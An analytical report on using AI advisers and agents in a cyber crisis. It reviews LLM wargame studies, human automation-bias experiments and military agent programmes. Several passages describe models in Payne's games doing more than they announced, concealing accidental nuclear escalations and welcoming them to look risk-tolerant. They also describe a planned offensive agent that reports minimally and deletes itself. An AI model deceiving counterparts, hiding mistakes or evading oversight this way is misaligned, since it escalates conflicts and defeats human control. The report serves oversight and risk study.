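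State A's commander also has a deadline, but the comparison has limits. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. In one deadline scenario, whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, defeat would destroy the model's government. A model could also attack on the last turn of a game without suffering retaliation, whereas State B could still retaliate after State A's ships had loaded. A system that treats the evening as the end of the crisis would give bad advice, so State A should check whether its own does.

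The separate announcements let Payne measure bluffing. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its words in 84 per cent of cases, but at the middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. If State A used one system both to draft its private message to State B and to suggest its next step, officers would need to compare the message with the suggested step.

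Payne also added accidents. Once a model chose an option at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have used their public statements to tell the other side that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. Some reasoned that the accident was useful because it would make them look more willing to take risks. Their opponents generally treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

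Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament were accidents of this kind, after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme options. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The models did not disclose accidents on their own, which may be Payne's most important result for cyber operations, where code can spread to systems that nobody meant to attack. A state that lets AI help with its crisis messages should therefore decide in advance to disclose such mistakes.

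The forecasts were good on average but sometimes badly wrong. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 per cent of them were at least 200 points too low, which is more than the distance from peace to moving nuclear weapons forward. A system that ranks responses by their risk of escalation relies on forecasts like these. As Payne says, twenty-one games are too few to give precise rates. Developers have also since replaced all three models.

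### How stable the answers are

An adviser that gives a different answer each time is hard to rely on, even if its answers are reasonable on average. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of models' answers on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about the control and spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

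In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Two Chinese models had the lowest and highest shares of answers that chose a nuclear option, with 8 per cent for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and the use of nuclear weapons (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model, so a single ranking from mild to aggressive would not describe it well.

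All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The researchers changed the order of the options every time and left the models' usual randomness switched on, so either could have caused the disagreement. Suppose that State A's system recommends disrupting the intruders' computers 20 per cent of the time. Staff who ask it five times have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting that advice at least once.

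The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This might be a sensible reflection of North Korea's position, though the researchers do not claim to know. Either way, tests with invented countries may not show how a model would advise a real one.

The benchmark has no cyber option, so a model that recommended disrupting the intruders' computers would have to classify that as either no escalation or conventional force. The choice would change its score.

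Advice can also change as a crisis develops. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about an American wildfire. Both the models and the students chose economic, security and political actions. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. The wildfire simulation had no second round, but in the second round of the other three, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

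The change in severity between rounds is more informative than the comparison with the students, whose decisions are not a standard of good judgement and numbered only 63 in the first round and 45 in the second. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices also became more severe. Yet the models' explanations mostly stressed stability, cooperation and reducing risk. Because a severe action may come with a soothing explanation, State A's staff should judge a recommendation by what it would do to State B.

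### Making models more cautious

Small changes can make a model much less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the eight-country simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model anyone can download. They tried two changes, adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions and lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

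| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.6 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.8 | 57% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |

Asking the model to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had already been rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

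Elbaum and Panter tested one small model, and only from the starting point without an incident, so their results do not show whether the same words would work after a cyberattack. In the Taiwan game, the president's instruction to avoid escalation did not restrain GPT-3.5. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, and instructions that always favour de-escalation could lead a model to advise against a response that State A needs. A lower temperature makes answers more uniform, but if the model's most likely answer is bad, staff will get it more often.

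### Why models escalate

Rivera and colleagues hypothesized that language models may lean toward escalation because they learn from international relations scholarship, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have since similarly argued that the training text contains a lot about coercion and nuclear strategy but few examples of de-escalation.

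Payne puts more weight on each model's disposition, which its developer can shape after the initial training. During that stage, people rate the model's answers and may reward mild ones. He thinks this could have made GPT-5.2 so reluctant to escalate that it would do so only when defeat was near. He cannot confirm this because outsiders do not have the necessary details of the training.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, suspect that the escalation comes from the games themselves. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and could propose any move. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without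 demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players went to nuclear war.

This is a useful clue, but the sample is tiny. League and Dawson mention "a few runs each" in one place and a "three-run study" in another. If they ran a version three times and saw no nuclear use, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since their players had neither a set goal nor a list of moves.

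No single cause explains all the evidence. Game design alone cannot explain why eight models gave different answers to identical questions in the nuclear benchmark, nor can a fixed disposition explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under a deadline. The training text is the hardest explanation to test, partly because it can account for opposite results.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in November 2025 in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The dispute was over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. ChatGPT used export bans, staged media footage and deniable underwater operations, but stayed below open conflict. Specialists on Russia thought its play was too measured to be realistic. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which included a penalty for escalation, and partly to training text,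 which she thinks leads models towards rational, middle-of-the-road answers. Researchers have therefore cited training text as a reason for both too much aggression and too little.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the text matters. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may differ enough to explain this, but other effects of changing the language may also explain it.

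League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players are given a goal and whether they choose from a list of moves or act freely. This would show how much the design of the game matters. It would not separate the effect of training text from that of disposition, since a model's disposition comes partly from its training text.

"Load the ships by this evening" combines an explicit goal with a deadline, and each of these came before a sharp rise in escalation in at least one experiment. Even before the dispute is settled, State A should test its system with that instruction, and with others that also state the importance of avoiding a war.

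### Red Kraken

The exercise that CSIS ran for members of Congress, with the AI agent Red Kraken playing China, is the closest in subject to State A's situation. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were parts of the transport system, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or the information it depends on, such as stolen passwords, false sensor readings and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent shifted from ports to logistics data, following the gaps that the American players left in their defences.

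CSIS considers the agent very effective at imitating Beijing, though its training made some resemblance likely. But the exercise did not test the kind of advice State A needs. The agent decided where to attack, people chose the defences, and no AI advised the victim on whether to watch, warn or retaliate. CSIS leaves the risk of escalation to later exercises.

### What a closer test would look like

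The experiments differ in the role they gave the model and in whether it could choose a cyber operation.

| Experiment | What the model did | Cyber operations among the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Governed eight countries | Yes, and some runs began with a cyberattack |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Simulated a team of advisers | Yes |
| Jaffer and Jones | Advised as nine officials | Yes, both spying and attack |
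| Payne | Led a nuclear power | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended one option | No |
| Solopova and colleagues | Chose for a country or organisation | Not a separate category |
| Elbaum and Panter | Governed eight countries | Yes, but no run began with a cyberattack |
| League and Dawson | Led a nuclear power | No fixed list |
| Wolfe | Played Russia | No fixed list |
| CSIS | Planned China's attacks | Every choice was one |

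The general weaknesses probably carry over to cyber advice, since there is no obvious reason why a model that changes its answer between runs, or becomes more aggressive under a deadline, would be steadier when advising on cyber operations. The rates cannot be carried over in the same way, because how readily a model threatens nuclear war is weak evidence of how often it would recommend disabling a server, which it might treat as a mild alternative. Results from the Taiwan games were mixed, with GPT-4 favouring cyber operations more than GPT-3.5 did in one game and avoiding cyberattacks in the other.

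Players in these games also usually knew who their opponent was and who had acted, so the games largely leave out the uncertainty that makes State A's decision so difficult. The organisers at George Mason University told both teams, halfway through a turn, that American intelligence had confirmed China's responsibility for the cyberattacks. State A has only a suspicion, and an adviser that treated it as confirmed could recommend an attack on the wrong country.

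A test closer to State A's situation would give the model the same records, conflicting reports and six-hour limit that State A's staff have, and ask it for advice. The options would range from watching the intruders to using armed force, and include a private warning. In other runs, the model would propose its own options, to check whether the list had influenced its advice.

Nobody can say for certain which response is best, but researchers could still check whether the advice changes for good reasons. They would alter one detail at a time:

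- **Attribution:** if the probability that State B is responsible falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the model should become less willing to recommend disrupting State B's computers.
- **Intent:** if the intruders start tampering with the backup records, it should give more weight to protecting the fuel orders.
- **Deadline:** if the ships sail tomorrow instead of tonight, it should make use of the extra time to gather evidence.
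- **Order of the options:** if the same options appear in a different order, the advice should stay the same.

People who know State B well could then play its leaders and respond to the recommended actions, seeing only what those leaders would see, such as a failed server or a private message. This would show whether a response that looks restrained to State A also looks restrained to State B. Experienced officers should face the same incident without the model, because the model's mistakes matter less if officers make the same ones. A separate test should examine how officers use the model's advice.

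If a model gives no dangerous advice in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit is about 1 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in how often a model recommends disruption, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also need to test many different incidents, because repeating one incident measures only how the model responds to that incident.

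Such a test is feasible because a model can answer thousands of questions in the time a human team needs for one game. Human opponents would be the expensive part, so they could play a smaller selection of the runs. State A would have to finish the test before a crisis, using the exact model and instructions it planned to rely on, and repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

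## Checking an AI recommendation before acting on it

Suppose State A's system recommends disrupting the intruders' computers. An officer has to approve this before anyone acts, but this requirement protects State A only if the officer can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to refuse it.

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the causes included errors in the automated identification and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that the systems keep humans in charge.

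### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead staff to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss something because the system did not flag it. State A's staff might attack the wrong computers, or fail to look for a second stolen account because the system reported only one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these mistakes with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This may be because people stop looking for errors when they rarely find any.

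Rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgement.

A stricter check can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An officer who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes. An officer who rejects eight of the bad ones but also rejects 18 good ones makes 20. The stricter officer still does less harm if following a bad recommendation is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That is probably true of a recommendation to attack a network in State B, but not of a recommendation to change a stolen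 password.

### Experiments with the public and the military

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a national security task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

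Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know a lot understand its limits.

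The pattern is plausible, but the low rate of changed answers among the most knowledgeable participants could reflect stubbornness as well as good judgement, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changed answers that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

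In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. When the AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18 per cent. (These cases made up 3.9 and 9.0 per cent of all the trials analysed.) The cadets were already better at identifying aircraft, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group made almost no distinction.

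Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 of the cadets' easier rounds, close to the roughly 524 in which they should have received AI advice, whether or not they agreed with it.

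Experienced personnel may be more sceptical of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

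Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study. The result counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. However, the team compared human and machine sources, which does not test whether personnel can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

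In a third military experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of AI software, identifying a rifle or a camera, sometimes incorrectly. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves. State A's commander can't see who sent the intruders, so may give the system's assessment more weight.

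Senior officers may also question some kinds of advice more than others. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in an imagined war. They said they trusted it more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. The survey measured attitudes, and the officers might behave differently in a crisis. But if they acted in line with their answers, they might question a recommendation to attack State B and still accept the AI attribution behind it.

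### Experiments with network defenders

There is less evidence about people who defend networks. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 online workers with jobs in software or IT services defend a simulated network against an AI attacker. Participants chose one of six points to protect in each of 40 rounds, and half of them saw forecasts of where the attack might go next.

Participants with forecasts protected 85.9 per cent of the data by value, and those without them protected 85.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with forecasts finished sooner, in 378 seconds on average instead of 460. They may have been deciding more efficiently or following the numbers without much thought, and the experiment couldn't show which. It also couldn't measure automation bias directly, because the forecasts did not recommend an action. Participants chose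 which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The human defenders were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure, while the automated defenders showed no such pattern. An officer's first judgement is therefore not a neutral standard for checking an AI recommendation.

Kramer and colleagues studied 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). Their findings about summaries may be the most relevant to State A. Summaries that language models wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. When analysts and models worked together, the summaries took less effort and were easier to read. A commander who sees only the finished summary has little chance of noticing an omission, so someone who has read the original records needs to check the summary.

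Over-reliance on language models was a central concern in interviews with 25 security practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

### Why people stop checking

Time pressure probably makes people rely more on advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Network staff may also have too many alerts to examine. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) links large numbers of poor-quality alerts to fatigue and worse decisions.

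Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that armed forces may add to the pressure by expecting faster decisions from fewer people once they have the software. They cite a report that Israeli forces closely supervised their AI targeting systems before October 2023 but later stopped checking targets one by one. Accounts differ, and Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* suggests that fear of the legal and professional consequences of a wrong choice also makes commanders more likely to defer to the AI.

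A fluent explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Probasco and colleagues note that the justifications language models make up tend to fit what the user expects. Yet according to the abstract of the Israeli study, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

The difference may be how easily people can check the explanation. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst on State A's staff can check "This account opened the backup records at 03:10" by looking for the entry, whereas "The behaviour suggests hostile intent" contains nothing to verify.

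When a system presents only one recommended option, the officer looks for a reason to reject it instead of comparing several responses. The wording of a forecast also affects how the officer checks it. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version lets the officer ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled this one.

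Finally, several people can make the same mistake if they all use the same system. Suppose five analysts each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If they work independently, a majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five take their answer from one system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority will also be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Payne found consistent differences between models, so a staff that uses only one model may also share its tendencies, including any tendency to escalate.

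### When the data are corrupted

An adversary can influence a recommendation without taking control of the AI system. It may be enough to delete some of the records the system reads, plant evidence that points to another country, or create so many false alarms that the real one is hard to find. The abstract of *Prediction and Judgment*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), predicts that data and human judgement will become attractive targets as armed forces adopt AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that there is extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI systems.

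State A is particularly exposed because its system searches records on a network where the intruders control an account that can alter those records. The staff base their belief that nothing has changed partly on evidence from that network. They should compare the important records with a source the intruders couldn't reach, such as an offline backup, or telephone the fuel depot and ask what it has been told to deliver.

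Data can also mislead without deception. Probasco and colleagues note that one very active sensor may provide most of the data, while units with poor communications provide very little. If State A monitors its supply system more closely than its other networks, the AI's output may suggest that the intruders are interested only in supplies.

### A checking procedure for State A

Once the staff have secured the stolen account, they can run five checks before acting on the AI's recommendation to disrupt the intruders' computers. No published experiment appears to have tested these checks together in a cyber crisis, and the times given are rough estimates.

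| Check | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Form a judgement before seeing the recommendation | Two analysts, working separately | 30 minutes |
| Request the strongest case for waiting | The system and one officer | 15 minutes |
| Vary the wording and assumptions | One analyst | 30 minutes |
| Argue State B's view | A separate team | 90 minutes |
| Record the reasons | The commander | 10 minutes |

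The middle three can run at the same time, so the whole procedure takes a little over two of the six hours.

**Form a judgement first.** Before seeing the AI's recommendation, the analysts write down who they think is responsible, how likely sabotage is and what they would do. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they have to decide first, so this check has the most direct support of the five. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, so people who see the AI's recommendation at the start may be easier to mislead than those results suggest. Analysts may defend their first answer against good advice, so they should also write down what evidence would change their minds.

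Before acting on an AI recommendation, the officer should request the strongest case for waiting. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias in their judgements more than asking them to be fair did. A language model can write a case for waiting in seconds, but it can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so the officer should look for facts in it that someone can confirm, such as an intelligence report due in two hours. The case must also cover what the intruders could do in the meantime, because the check fails if it makes waiting seem to carry no risk.

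An analyst can check whether the recommendation depends on wording or assumptions by asking again with the options in a different order, a lower probability that State B is responsible, and no evening deadline. Earlier experiments showed that details like these can change a model's advice, but they did not show that this check improves decisions. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong, because every version of the question could draw on the same corrupted record. Staff might also keep rephrasing until they get the answer they want. State A can prevent this by fixing the list of variations before a crisis and showing the commander every result.

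One check is to **argue State B's view**, since merely imagining the other side's thinking seems to help very little. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, in *Role Thinking* (2011), asked people to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by considering how each side saw the situation. Students were right 33 per cent of the time and naval postgraduates 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups acted out the conflicts with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

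State A's second team should therefore play State B's leaders against officers playing State A, and respond to the proposed attack as it would look from State B's capital. This is the slowest check, and it can fail if the team knows too little about State B, uses the same AI system or knows which answer the commander wants. The team should include someone who doubts the recommendation, because the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed with a group prompted better thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate.

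The commander should record what the system recommended, what the analysts thought beforehand, which facts people confirmed and why the chosen response is better than the alternatives. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. The record may also help to meet legal duties to verify information. It is of little use if the commander writes it after acting or copies the system's explanation.

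The checks should be able to overturn the officers' judgment as well as the system's recommendation. For example, if both analysts wanted to secure only the known account, but the system pointed to a second one and the login records confirmed it, the analysts should accept that they missed something. If the checks leave serious doubt, or there is no time to finish them, the commander should prefer a response that State A can undo.

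### What commanders should arrange beforehand

CSET makes five recommendations to commanders who use decision support systems, and Probasco and colleagues explain them in more detail in their paper. All five concern people and organisation, because the paper treats human oversight as the last line of defence when the technology fails.

- **Set conditions for use.** Commanders should decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system, and be ready to withdraw it when circumstances change. State A might let its system search records but stop it from ranking attacks while intruders can alter its data.
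- **Train and qualify the operators.** They need both classroom study and practice. If a system supports lethal decisions, they should also pass an examination suited to their role.
- **Keep certifying the whole unit.** A qualified operator can still belong to a staff that uses the system badly. Units should log how they use it and share the results with data scientists and other evaluators.
- **Appoint an AI safety officer.** This person advises operators, passes on new information about risks and reports problems, much as weapons safety officers already do.
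- **Document mistakes and harm.** Commanders should record both software faults and user errors, and consider making some of the reports public.

The experiments support training more clearly than the other measures. West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, although Kahn and colleagues could not prove that the cadets' training was the reason. The content of the training probably matters. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge trust AI too much, a short course on what the system can do might make State A's staff less careful. Operators should practise on cases where the system is wrong, mixed with enough correct recommendations that they don't learn to reject everything.

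Public incident reports could also help in a crisis. Probasco and colleagues suggest that a habit of reporting failures might help rivals communicate when one side's AI malfunctions in a way that looks aggressive. If State A had disclosed such failures before, State B might be a little more willing to believe that the next one was an accident.

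## Limiting what AI agents may do without approval

State A's checking procedure takes a little over two hours. An attacker who changes methods every few minutes could do a lot of harm in that time, which is the main argument for letting AI agents act without waiting for an officer. A commander can allow this through pre-authorised actions, which someone approves in advance for a defined situation. For example, State A might have decided months ago that an agent may lock any supply account that starts deleting fuel orders at night.

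### The case for speed

Volt Typhoon could build a new chain of relays in less than two minutes. If State A's officers need ten minutes to approve each block, such a group could have switched to new relays several times before the first block takes effect.

On 27 April 2026, the US Army put this problem to executives from 14 technology companies at AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, a half-day event at the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the scenario, set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy's AI attacks repeatedly, adapting to the Army's defences faster than people can respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the Army was already good at using AI to detect intrusions and now wanted agents that could respond to them. Lieutenant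 General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said it was "just unrealistic" to tell people to repair flaws faster.

They may be right, but the exercise did not test their claim. The speed of the attacks was a premise of the scenario, and the event was a discussion with no detailed simulation. Participating companies included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell cyber defences and so have a financial interest in the answer.

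The most important result was an idea for a policy that would vary the degree of human involvement with the situation. Pugh raised the question because the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack in wartime than in peacetime. Eubank told his team to work out a "risk continuum", a scale showing how much freedom agents should have in different conditions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), he left with 19 points to work on, none of them a specific product.

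A scale of this kind would give agents more freedom in a crisis, when fast attacks and dangerous misunderstandings are both more likely. That would make sense if a slow defence were the only danger, but State B would also be most likely to take a mistake for an attack at that point. How serious this is depends mostly on whether the agents can affect anything outside State A's own network.

### The US Army's agents

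In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up a small unit, Task Force Lexington, to build AI agents. Each agent learns one job, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion), and works while a person watches. Staff correct its mistakes and retrain it. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported in August that the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and was using agents to search the Pentagon's network every day. By October, the task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, DefenseScoop reported.

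A governance board in the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Eubank said in October that all work still had a "human in the loop", which usually means a person approves an action before it happens. Two months earlier, in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, he had described people as both "in and on the loop". A person on the loop watches and can intervene, but does not approve each step. Ceder also reports that the agent teams checked in with their human teams daily. Daily check-ins may be enough for analysis, but they would come far too late to correct an agent that was locking naval accounts.

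Eubank said an agent had done in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If so, nobody could check all of its work by repeating it by hand, and supervisors would have to rely on samples or other software. He also said the command planned to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and that so far none of its agents had strayed.

The Army is designing a separate set of agents to take defensive action. In October it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026). An earlier DefenseScoop article, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), describes the project's requirements. Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before each level of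 response. They must also have a complete record of its actions, a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds, and an undo function. The actions include changing firewalls and repairing software flaws, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). Pugh expects these agents to work with a human operator at first and perhaps alone later.

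### Agents for offensive operations

The same command told potential contractors that a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE was "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to documents revealed in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an October article in The Intercept. The programme's AI agents would find their way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or completely, or deleting it.

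Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a public event page on which the organisers said the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". They received 65 papers from industry and chose one company on 8 October. Their June slides gave a prototype date of around 23 November, but there was still no contract in October.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's report, the Army could set triggers in advance that determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would report back as little as possible and in effect destroy themselves when they had finished.

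These features would help an attacker stay hidden, but they conflict with the safeguards the Army wants for Project Griffin. A stop order may not reach an agent that rarely communicates, and an agent that deletes itself may also delete the record of what it did. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage. The programme is at an early stage, and its designers may have safeguards that the documents do not cover.

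### Why the network boundary matters

If an agent locks an account in State A's supply system, State A's staff know what the account is for and can unlock it. State B loses, at most, access it had no right to. If the agent disables a computer in State B, State A's staff may not know what else that computer does and may be unable to repair it. State B's officers will see an attack during a crisis. They will not be able to tell that software chose the target, and State A would find it hard to convince them that it did.

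Operations on foreign networks normally need higher-level approval than routine defence, so an agent that moves from defence to foreign networks can also commit a government to a course of action its leaders have not approved.

Mistakes on State A's own networks can still be serious. An agent that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 2,000 naval accounts will lock out 20 people on the morning the ships are due to load. But State A can find and correct this mistake without having to explain it to State B.

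The boundary can be hard to locate. The navy may keep its records on a commercial cloud service that also serves other customers, or the intruders may be working through a hijacked router that belongs to a shop in a third country. Deception is also difficult to classify. Pugh wants Project Griffin's tools to "detect, divert and deceive" intruders. A false fuel schedule on State A's own server is a defensive measure, but if intruders copy the file and it runs code on their computer, State A has acted on someone else's system. State A should therefore classify an action by where its effects occur, regardless of where the agent runs.

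Even an agent with the correct target may cause unintended harm, because it may have to pass through other systems to reach that target. Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security company, asked in The Intercept's report what would happen if an adversary were directing its attack from inside an American water utility. The agent might disable the utility while trying to reach the adversary.

### How two automated defences could provoke each other

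Suppose that both states in the running example use agents that may act outside their own networks. A conflict between them could develop like this:

1. A criminal group probes State A's supply system through a hijacked computer in State B.
2. State A's agent blocks that computer and scans others near it to find out who is responsible.
3. State B's agent classifies the scan as preparation for an attack and disables the computer it came from.
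4. State A's agent has now lost a sensor during a crisis. It rates this as an attack, scans more widely and disables several computers in State B.
5. Each government receives a report that the other has attacked it.

Each step in this hypothetical sequence follows from a rule a sensible officer might have approved. Neither government wanted a confrontation, and the criminals may not have wanted one either.

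Software has produced this kind of spiral in a harmless setting. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers were using programs to price the same biology book. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the competitor's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the biologist Michael Eisen watched the price of one copy rise above 23 million dollars before someone noticed.

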